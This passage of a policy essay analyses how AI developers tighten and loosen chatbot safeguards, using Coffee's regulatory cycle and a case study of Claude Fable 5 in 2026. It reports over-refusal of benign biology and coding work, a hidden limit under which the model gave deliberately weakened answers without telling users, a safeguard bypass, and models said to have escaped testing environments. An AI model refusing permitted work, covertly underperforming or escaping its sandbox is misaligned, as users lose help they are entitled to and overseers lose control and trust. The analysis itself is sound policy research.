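A historian therefore gets the same refusal as a would-be attacker. The rule also covers details that are easy to find elsewhere, so each refusal probably prevents little harm. The theory of collateral censorship can explain why a company might adopt it anyway. If an attacker's chat history showed that ChatGPT had described an earlier massacre to him, OpenAI's reputation would suffer even if he could have read the same facts in an encyclopedia. Alternatively, OpenAI may believe that a conversation about past killers can encourage a disturbed person in a way that an article does not. *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), a Reuters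 report published by Deccan Chronicle, linked the rules to growing scrutiny of AI companies but did not identify any single incident that caused them.

OpenAI also disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, which it said were helping to disrupt violent plans. A referral at least lets a company point to a harm it may have prevented. But Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. One of the two news reports OpenAI cited concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing a plan to kill his son. He spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt, and nobody can know what he would have done otherwise.

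OpenAI has promised a report on such safeguards every six months, starting in early 2027. According to Rijo, it has not committed to including error rates for the system that guesses users' ages. Without those rates, nobody outside the company will be able to tell how many adults the rules for teenagers restrict.

### The regulatory sine curve

Restrictions that tighten after a scandal may loosen once people stop talking about it. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012), John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, describes a similar cycle in financial regulation, which he calls the "regulatory sine curve". After a crash, legislators pass strict laws. Regulators then implement them half-heartedly, enforcement weakens, and eventually legislators cut the laws back.

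Coffee bases the explanation on Olson's theory of groups. Investors are numerous and scattered, so banks usually have more influence over the rules. A crisis makes the public angry enough for a political entrepreneur, like those in Wilson's account, to organize the investors. Once the anger fades, the banks still have their lobbyists and their reasons to want looser rules.

His chief example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US response to the 2008 financial crisis. The act required regulators to limit the bonuses that encourage bankers to take risks. They drafted detailed rules but had adopted none when Coffee wrote about the act again in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018). The act also placed banks with more than $50 billion in assets under close supervision, but Congress later raised the threshold to $250 billion.

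By contrast, the laws that followed the crash of 1929 survived largely intact for about half a century. Coffee suggests that they lasted longer because that crash had more vivid villains, whose misdeeds the laws prohibited. After a swindle like Bernie Madoff's, nobody could have campaigned to repeal the rules on mutual funds. But few voters care about the size at which a bank needs extra supervision. Looser lending rules also please almost everyone in the short run, including many of the people a crash would hurt.

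Not all of this loosening is a mistake. A law Congress passed in 2002, after an earlier wave of scandals, led to required audits of companies' internal controls. The audits cost too much for small companies, and regulators soon relaxed the requirement for them. Coffee also thinks the $50 billion threshold was probably too low, though $250 billion may be too high. Some critics go further and argue that laws passed after a crash are always flawed.

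The cycle is not inevitable either. European governments did less than the United States immediately after 2008, but by 2018 they had also undone far less. Coffee attributes this to the European Union's divided politics, in which no single election can give one party control. Ziegler and Woolley (2015) found in *After Dodd-Frank* that even in the United States, an alliance of small organizations and other groups kept industry from dominating the new rules as it had in earlier reforms.

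### Telling a cycle from a slide

A steady slide toward permissiveness produces many loosenings, but so does a cycle of tightening and loosening. In a cycle, the measured trend depends on the starting date. Suppose a chatbot refuses 20% of a fixed set of borderline requests. After a scandal, its developer raises this to 35%, then lowers it by one percentage point a month for a year. The chatbot now refuses 23%, which is more than before the scandal but less than just after it.

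A researcher who began measuring just after the scandal would report a fall of 12 points, while one who began just before it would report a rise of three. If the decline were steady, both would find a fall. Researchers can detect net drift in a cycle only by comparing the same stage of two cycles, such as just before one scandal and just before the next.

The timing and size of changes can also help distinguish Coffee's cycle from a steady slide. If Coffee's pattern applies, restrictions should tighten in large steps soon after incidents and loosen in small steps when attention has moved elsewhere. A steady slide would include no tightening large enough to interrupt it. Some restrictions should also last longer than others under Coffee's pattern. Limits on sexual images of children should survive because everyone understands them and remembers the scandal, while the threshold of a chemistry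 classifier should loosen sooner.

Coffee's theory concerns laws, and a company's own restrictions may behave differently. A developer can loosen a classifier's threshold in a day, while bank lobbyists need years to weaken a statute. But a lawsuit can continue for years after journalists lose interest, so limits a company adopts for fear of lawsuits may erode more slowly than those it adopts to quiet the press. Parental controls and Grok's image limits are too recent to test this.

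If a developer launches a model with strict restrictions and later relaxes them as planned, the relaxation can look like the second half of a crisis-driven cycle even if there was no crisis. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the developer intended at launch and what happened before the relaxation. Claude Fable 5 is an unusually useful case because Anthropic publicly explained many of its changes.

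### Claude Fable 5, June to November 2026

The table classifies each step by its effect on what users could get from the model.

| Date | Step | Kind of change | What Anthropic reported about missed harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch with a wide safety margin | Starting point | No rate in its later accounts of the launch |
| June 10 | Made a hidden limit on AI research visible | Neither loosening nor tightening | Nothing in its statement |
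| June 12 | Suspended the model after a US government order | Tightening | Not applicable, since nobody could use the model |
| July 1 | Restored it with a stricter cybersecurity classifier | Tightening | Under 1% for one known bypass, but no overall rate |
| August 7 | Updated the biology classifier | Refinement, perhaps with some loosening | No rate |
| November 30 | Announced a pause in releasing new models | No change to Fable 5 | No rate in the announcement |

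Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a few trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. The margin was therefore wide before Fable 5 had been involved in any public scandal. This could reflect fear of a future scandal or a sincere judgment that the model was dangerous.

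People immediately complained that harmless requests triggered the safeguards, as Anthropic had expected. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

The angriest reaction concerned a limit that users could not see. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Claude Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page document and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic. Within hours, researchers, including some who usually supported the company's views on safety, were accusing it of "secret sabotage". By the next day Anthropic had apologized and said it would make the limit visible.

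The critics got Anthropic to tell users when the limit applies, but the company did not say it would answer more of these requests. Its spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company adjusted the classifiers. A visible limit is less of a problem for researchers, who can switch to another model once they know about it, but it is also easier to complain about. The argument that pressure favors loosening depends on blocked users noticing the block, and this safeguard kept them from noticing. The protest began because people read Anthropic's disclosure, so a less open company might have avoided it.

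On June 12 the US government applied export controls to both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic described the bypass as minor. The researchers' report included one demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw, and Anthropic says every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new, while Anthropic lost all use of its newest product for 19 days. In the threshold model, the developer's share of the harm was then far greater than 1. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the bypass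 minor, and the government may have worried more about what the next one would expose.

Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1 with the stricter cybersecurity classifier described in the opening section. This tightening resembles collateral censorship because a change made to satisfy the government also burdened ordinary programmers, whose harmless work the classifier now flagged more often. The classifier's success rate of over 99% applies only to the reported technique, so outsiders cannot use it to judge how many harmful requests of other kinds the classifier missed before or after the change.

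Anthropic also complained that the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is, and governments no agreed standard for when to act. It began drafting a severity score with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score would depend on how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A shared score might make the next official reaction more proportionate, but the companies that help write it have an interest in keeping scores low.

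Without a miss rate, it is harder to tell whether the August 7 update, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, was a refinement or a loosening. Anthropic says the classifier had become better at distinguishing harmless from dual-use questions, which would make the update a refinement. But Anthropic also says it had narrowed the safety margin, which could let a few more harmful requests through.

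People with everyday questions, such as those about their symptoms or lab results, gained the most. Professional biologists gained much less, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. Olson's theory would predict the reverse, since a blocked biologist has far more reason to organize than someone with a single question about a blood test. Anthropic judged the biologists' requests to be more dangerous, and that seems to have mattered more than who had the strongest reason to complain. Anthropic promised the biologists a separate route through programs for vetted researchers.

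On November 30, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying the classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. Amodei did not say what the standard was or how far short they fell. The pause left Fable 5's restrictions unchanged, but users had to wait for stronger models. It was separate from the delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. That delay was mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

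### A slide, a cycle or a plan

A steady slide does not describe these six months. The largest change was the suspension, and the model came back stricter than before.

The cybersecurity restriction comes closer to Coffee's cycle. Anthropic tightened it suddenly after an official alarm, then partly relaxed it with Fable 5.1 by letting users search for software vulnerabilities. But Coffee expects rules to erode because the public has stopped paying attention, and that probably was not the case here. Johnson describes a summer in which models from several companies escaped their testing environments and in some cases hacked real systems, followed by an election in which many voters turned against AI. People therefore had recent reasons to worry about AI and hacking when Anthropic relaxed the restriction.

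Biology had no comparable crisis. Anthropic relaxed its near-total block on biology two months after the launch, as it had said it would. That plan explains the change better than a steady slide toward looser restrictions or a cycle of tightening and loosening, though users' complaints may have affected how quickly Anthropic acted.

Anthropic fixed the reported bypass faster than the excessive blocking in biology, which is the opposite of what the pressure claim predicts. It had a fix for the bypass in place 19 days after the government's order, while the excessive blocking lasted 59 days, and longer in some research fields. The comparison is rough, because the errors were not equally serious and a classifier that recognizes one technique is probably easier to build than one that sorts the whole of biology. Anthropic also had an exceptional reason to hurry with the bypass, since it could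 not offer Fable 5 to anyone until the government was satisfied.

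## What would offset the pressure to loosen

Pressure sometimes favors tightening, as the quick fix for the bypass of Fable 5 showed. In the threshold model, a developer loosens too far when it bears a larger share of the loss from mistaken blocks than of the harm from bad answers. Remedies can reduce the loss from mistaken blocks or make the developer bear more of the harm from bad answers. They can also change what the developer measures, how it approves updates and what its rivals are allowed to do.

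### Making restrictions easier to live with

A more accurate classifier is the most attractive remedy because it can reduce both kinds of error at once. But improving a classifier takes work, and Anthropic spent several weeks on the biology update that cut Fable 5's fallbacks by about 85%. The developer also still has to decide how strict the system will be, because it can use the improvement to block fewer harmless requests, miss fewer harmful ones, or do some of each. A developer that hears mostly about mistaken blocks will probably choose to reduce those.

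Developers can also improve the model's own judgment. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that this reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model would have made anyway. They trained a small model to better tell harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar. On harmful prompts, it received one reward for exploring the dangerous reading of the prompt in its reasoning and another for ending with a safe answer. The model balanced safety and over-refusal better than other open models of its size, and about as well as one more than four times as large. But its reasoning can contain harmful material that a developer would have to hide from users, and the method may work differently on models as large as those behind ChatGPT or Claude.

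A developer can also make refusals less annoying without answering more harmful requests. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 480 people in the United States. Each participant saw eight requests to a chatbot, half with a harmless motive and half with a malicious one. For example, a request for classic jokes came either from a humorist compiling a book or from someone who wanted to turn the jokes against a group of people. GPT-4o had written the answers in advance. Participants rated each answer on seven-point scales, for measures such as how helpful and how frustrating it was and whether they would use the chatbot again.

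| Kind of answer | What the chatbot did | How participants rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Gave everything the user asked for | Best |
| Partial answer | Gave general information without usable details, and didn't mention leaving anything out | Less than half the drop caused by a flat refusal, on the positive measures |
| Explained refusal | Declined and gave a reason | In between, slightly ahead of redirection |
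| Redirection | Declined and offered something related but safer | In between |
| Flat refusal | Declined in a few words | Worst |

The motive participants acted out made almost no difference to their ratings. They liked full answers best even when playing someone with bad intentions, so better wording can weaken a company's incentive to answer but not remove it. Participants saw only one answer to each request, and they were acting out motives, so a user with a real problem might react differently.

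Partial answers are close to what developers call safe completions, in which the model gives as much help as it safely can instead of choosing between a full answer and a refusal. However, the chatbot in this experiment made its partial answers deliberately vague without saying so, and they may have scored well partly because participants did not realize it was withholding information. Claude Fable 5's hidden limit on AI research also weakened answers without users' knowledge, and researchers were furious when they found out. The experiment did not test partial answers in which the chatbot said what it had left out. Redirection, the closest option tested, scored lower than the vague answers.

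Current training may discourage partial answers of either kind. Zheng and colleagues found that nine language models seldom gave them. The reward models that score answers during training often ranked partial answers below every other kind of refusal, so developers who want more of them may first have to change how they are scored.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) also found that people viewed an AI's refusals less negatively when it explained them. The experiment, with about 600 participants, varied how often the AI refused and whether it explained why. The number of refusals made no clear difference overall, though frequent refusals bothered people with a strong need for definite answers. These results are exploratory and concern people's impressions, not whether they came back.

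Wording may matter less when a user is in distress. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study based on interviews with 16 users and mental health professionals, found that the harm from refusals during emotional support depended partly on what users had expected beforehand and how they coped afterward. A chatbot that will not discuss a subject might therefore do less harm if it says so before the user confides in it.

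### Vetted access for professionals

Vetted access lets a developer keep a strict limit for the public while relaxing it for people whose identity and work it has checked. It can give a virologist a needed answer, whereas a politer refusal would be of little use. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Anthropic developed the program's access to Claude Mythos 5.1 with the US government and, at that model's launch, offered this access only to US organizations. The first participants have enrolled, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*.

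Anthropic has a similar program for security professionals. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, and a team can apply for the one that suits its work. The generally available models still block most cybersecurity work.

In the threshold model, vetting lowers p, the chance that a request is harmful. Suppose 1% of requests from the public for help with a certain virus are harmful, but only 0.05% of those from vetted laboratories are. If society's threshold is 0.1%, the chatbot should refuse the public and help the laboratories.

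Professional credentials are imperfect evidence of good intentions, though. Anthropic has blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Anthropic also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological and chemical weapons programs, which presumably employ well-qualified people. So a developer still has to monitor vetted users.

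Vetting also takes time and may exclude students and independent researchers. Less obviously, it can slow improvements for everyone else. Hirschman observed that when the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, the public schools lose their most effective critics. If the biologists with the most to complain about get separate access, a developer will feel less pressure to loosen the public classifier, but also less to make it more accurate.

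### Making the developer bear more of the harm

In the threshold model, when a developer bore half the loss from mistaken blocks and 1% of the harm, it blocked only requests with more than a 4.8% chance of being harmful. Liability would lower that threshold by raising the developer's share of the harm.

| Developer's share of the harm | Blocks when the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8% |
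| 10% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0.1%, the best threshold for society |
| 100% | 0.05% |

A company that pays for all the harm but bears only half the loss from blocking is too strict. Courts would find it hard to set the right share of the harm for the company to pay, because they can see the harm but not the thousands of users a stricter chatbot would have blocked.

A rule based on fault could limit this problem. Amodei, quoted by Mowshowitz, says AI companies should be responsible for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A company that had taken reasonable care would then owe nothing for the remaining harm, so it would have less reason to block everything slightly risky. Courts would still have to decide what counts as reasonable. Amodei also says, and Mowshowitz agrees, that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits and that lawsuits alone cannot ensure safety.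 Liability is least effective where nobody can trace the harm or the damage exceeds what the company can pay.

Incident reporting helps trace harm to a bypass, because officials who know about the bypass can look for its victims, while outsiders would not know where to look. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and to share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them.

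If reporting incidents leads to punishment, companies have a reason not to look for them. Until 2025 OpenAI was not searching conversations for psychological distress, so a duty to report every known case would have produced few reports. Lawmakers could require companies to search for certain harms, or penalize a harm less if the company found and reported it promptly. However, a duty to search would mean more monitoring of private conversations.

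### Publishing both errors

A company that bears a fair share of both costs can still choose badly if it measures only one. In the earlier example of a million requests, 100 of them harmful, the classifier wrongly blocked about 10,000 requests and missed one harmful one. Suppose a new classifier wrongly blocks 1,500 and misses three. The change spares users 8,500 mistaken blocks and allows two more harmful answers. If a mistaken block costs B and a harmful answer costs H, the change is worth making when

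2H < 8,500B, or H < 4,250B.

So the change is worth making only if one miss does less harm than 4,250 mistaken blocks. If the company publishes only the fall in mistaken blocks from 10,000 to 1,500, it can truthfully announce an 85% reduction, but nobody outside the company can do this calculation. The same announcement would be true of all three classifiers in the next table.

| Harmful requests missed, before and after | Additional misses | Worth making if one miss costs less than |
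|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | Any amount |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 4,250 mistaken blocks |
| 1 and 18 | 17 | 500 mistaken blocks |

If a miss does as much damage as 999 mistaken blocks, as in the threshold model, the first two changes are improvements and the third is a mistake. Readers could not tell from Anthropic's announcement of its biology update which row applied.

Even with both figures, comparing the new classifier only with the old one can be misleading. Suppose the new classifier could also run at a stricter setting, with 4,000 mistaken blocks and one miss. The looser setting avoids 2,500 mistaken blocks but allows two more misses, which is worthwhile only if a miss does less harm than 1,250 mistaken blocks. If a miss does as much harm as 2,000 mistaken blocks, the company should adopt the new classifier but run it at the stricter setting. Outsiders could see this only if the company reported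 results at several settings.

Estimating H requires knowing what the model could do for an attacker. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a 2025 proposal from the research organization FAR.AI, recommends that companies report both a model's dangerous abilities without safeguards and how well its safeguards withstand attack. In its demonstration, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75% of questions about hazardous chemistry correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests based on those questions, while o1 complied with fewer than 15%. Both measurements are needed because the two models would have seemed equally dangerous if tested only on knowledge, and a model that rarely refuses may still do no harm if it knows nothing useful.

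Developers can measure how often a classifier misses harmful prompts. A tester needs nearly 800 harmful prompts for each version to reliably distinguish a miss rate of 1% from one of 3%. Keeping the prompts realistic is harder because attackers change their methods. A developer that tunes its classifier to a fixed set of prompts will also get better scores without making the system much safer. Someone outside the product team could hold back part of the set and regularly replace that part with new prompts.

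Companies have reasons not to publish how often their safeguards fail. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to resist because of the cost of hiring experts, the value of usage data to competitors, and the legal and reputational risk of revealing that safeguards work badly. The first company to publish its failures would give plaintiffs and journalists a figure that its rivals had not disclosed. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore conclude that policymakers must require publication if companies will not volunteer it.

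OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will be a partial test of voluntary publication. According to Sina's *OpenAI将于2027年初发布首份安全报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, it will cover the second half of 2026 and discuss violence prevention, other community safety issues and how effective the company's safeguards are. By that description, a safeguard can look effective even if it also stops many harmless conversations.

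OpenAI already has one source of data on mistaken restrictions. Constantin reports that adults whom its system treats as teenagers can prove their age through Persona, a verification company. Counting the adults who do so would give a minimum for the number of these errors. The true number would be higher because some adults won't notice the restrictions and others won't want to hand over identification.

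### What outside evaluators look for

Outside evaluators can check figures that a company has an interest in presenting favorably. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June tightening. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. That finding is reassuring about harmful requests slipping through, but it does not show how much harmless coding work the stricter version interrupted.

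An evaluator's mission affects which errors it finds. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media tested the product and found that it failed in five areas. A child safety group has good reason to look for too little restriction, just as a free-speech group has good reason to look for too much. If a company hears from only one of them, outside evaluation could add to the imbalance in pressure. Evaluators would avoid this by reporting how often the same product restricts too little and how often it restricts too much.

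Amodei proposes that companies admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some, and Amodei says a White House accord has recommended similar steps across the industry. Embedded evaluators could notice an unannounced threshold change that someone testing the public chatbot could easily miss. But they would depend on the company for access and probably couldn't publish everything they saw, so their independence would need protection.

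### Letting safety results overrule engagement

A company can measure both errors and still release whichever version users like best. To prevent this, it can set a limit before an A/B test begins and reject any version that exceeds it, however well that version does on engagement. A limit on sycophancy, for example, would have given the testers who disliked HH something firmer than their impressions to weigh against its good user metrics.

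A fixed baseline would prevent the drift that can arise when a company compares each version only with the last. Suppose a chatbot fails to block 1% of harmful test requests, and the company rejects any update that raises this rate by more than 0.5 percentage points. Ten updates that each add 0.4 points would all pass, raising the rate to 5%. If the company instead required every version to stay within one point of the original release, it would reject the third update, which would bring the rate to 2.2%.

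Vetoes also block good updates by accident. If a company runs 20 independent safety tests and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a safe update has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The company can repeat a failed test on new prompts or reserve the veto for a few important measures. It should also limit how often a model refuses acceptable requests, or the model could pass the safety tests by refusing more.

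OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra shows that safety results can stop a release. But there is little evidence on whether such vetoes reduce drift over many small updates. A product team under pressure may also ask for a higher limit instead of a safer model, so only people whom the company does not judge by engagement should be able to change the limit.

### Binding rivals together

A company with a strict veto may lose customers to a rival without one. In the earlier game between two firms, each gained $10 million a year by loosening, whatever the other did. An expected penalty above $10 million a year would make loosening unprofitable for both. If regulators caught one violation in five, the fine would have to exceed $50 million. Both firms would then keep the restriction and earn more than if both had loosened it. Even companies that dislike regulation could therefore benefit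 from a rule that also binds their rivals.

Anthropic has called for "strong regulation" that applies the same safety rules to all developers of the most advanced models. Amodei's outline for such a law consists of risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on the speed at which AI can improve itself, and measures to pace the development of advanced AI. These provisions mainly concern severe dangers and the pace of development, so they would have little effect on a chatbot's warmth or its rules on erotica, where competition for consumers is probably strongest.

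Amodei wants any federal law to mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz agrees for the most advanced systems, but is open to federal law overriding state law on subjects such as deepfakes and child safety. One national rule is easier for a company to follow than 50 different ones, but it also means a single successful lobbying campaign could loosen the restriction everywhere.

Uniform rules have other drawbacks. They could strengthen the largest companies, as Kireyev and Vitorino found. Regulators would struggle to enforce them on models that people download and run on their own computers. Legislators may need years to correct a rule that a developer could have changed in a day.

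A shared standard for judging safeguard failures is a less demanding way to coordinate. The June bypass would presumably have rated low on the severity score that Anthropic is drafting with other companies, because it added little to existing tools. For the most severe class of bypasses, Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary fixes immediately. If governments adopted the score, a company would also find it harder to dismiss a serious bypass. But the score covers only failures to block. An equivalent score for mistaken blocks might consider how many people a restriction affects, how much they lose and whether they can get help elsewhere.

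### The risk of locking in mistakes

Vetoes, penalties and long reviews that apply only to loosening will protect bad restrictions along with good ones. In the protein-design tests by Weidener and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 refused far more benign requests than Opus 4.5, with no measured gain in safety. A rule requiring months of evidence before any loosening would make scientists wait for a correction that the test results already supported.

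Such a rule could make chatbots less safe at launch. Anthropic blocked almost all biology in Fable 5 because it expected to narrow the block later. If it had expected every relaxation to be slow and difficult, it might have started with a weaker block or held back the whole model. In an emergency, a developer would also hesitate to tighten a restriction it could not easily loosen again.

These objections are much weaker against rules that treat tightening and loosening the same way. For either change, a developer could require a written reason and a measurement, on the same prompts before and after, of what share of harmless requests the restriction blocks and what share of harmful ones it lets through. The waiting period would also be the same, though a change that reduced one kind of error without increasing the other could skip it. In an emergency, the developer could tighten or loosen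 a restriction immediately, but the change would expire after, say, 30 days unless the evidence supported it.

Delaying a change is useful only if testers use the time to find faults that they missed the first time. If a million requests arrive each day, delaying the new classifier in the worked example by 14 days means 119,000 more mistaken blocks and 28 fewer harmful answers. The ratio of mistaken blocks to harmful answers is the same as for the change itself, so the delay alone achieves nothing.

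Rules that treat loosening and tightening alike can still favor one side in practice. Delaying both equally preserves whatever restrictions exist, so after a strict launch it mostly preserves mistaken blocks. A developer could counter this by announcing at launch which parts of its safety margin it considers temporary and when it will review them. Evidence standards can also favor one side. If a developer required proof of actual harm, few tightenings would pass, because prevented harms leave no record. Error rates on prepared prompts are fairer, since a tester can measure wrongly blocked and wrongly allowed requests in the same way.

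Loosening a restriction should arguably be somewhat harder than tightening it when a mistake would be irreversible. A longer wait before loosening a restriction on pathogen research may be worth the burden on biologists, particularly if vetted access reduces it. The same wait would be hard to justify for a restriction on crude jokes, because a developer that loosened it too far could reverse the change the next day.
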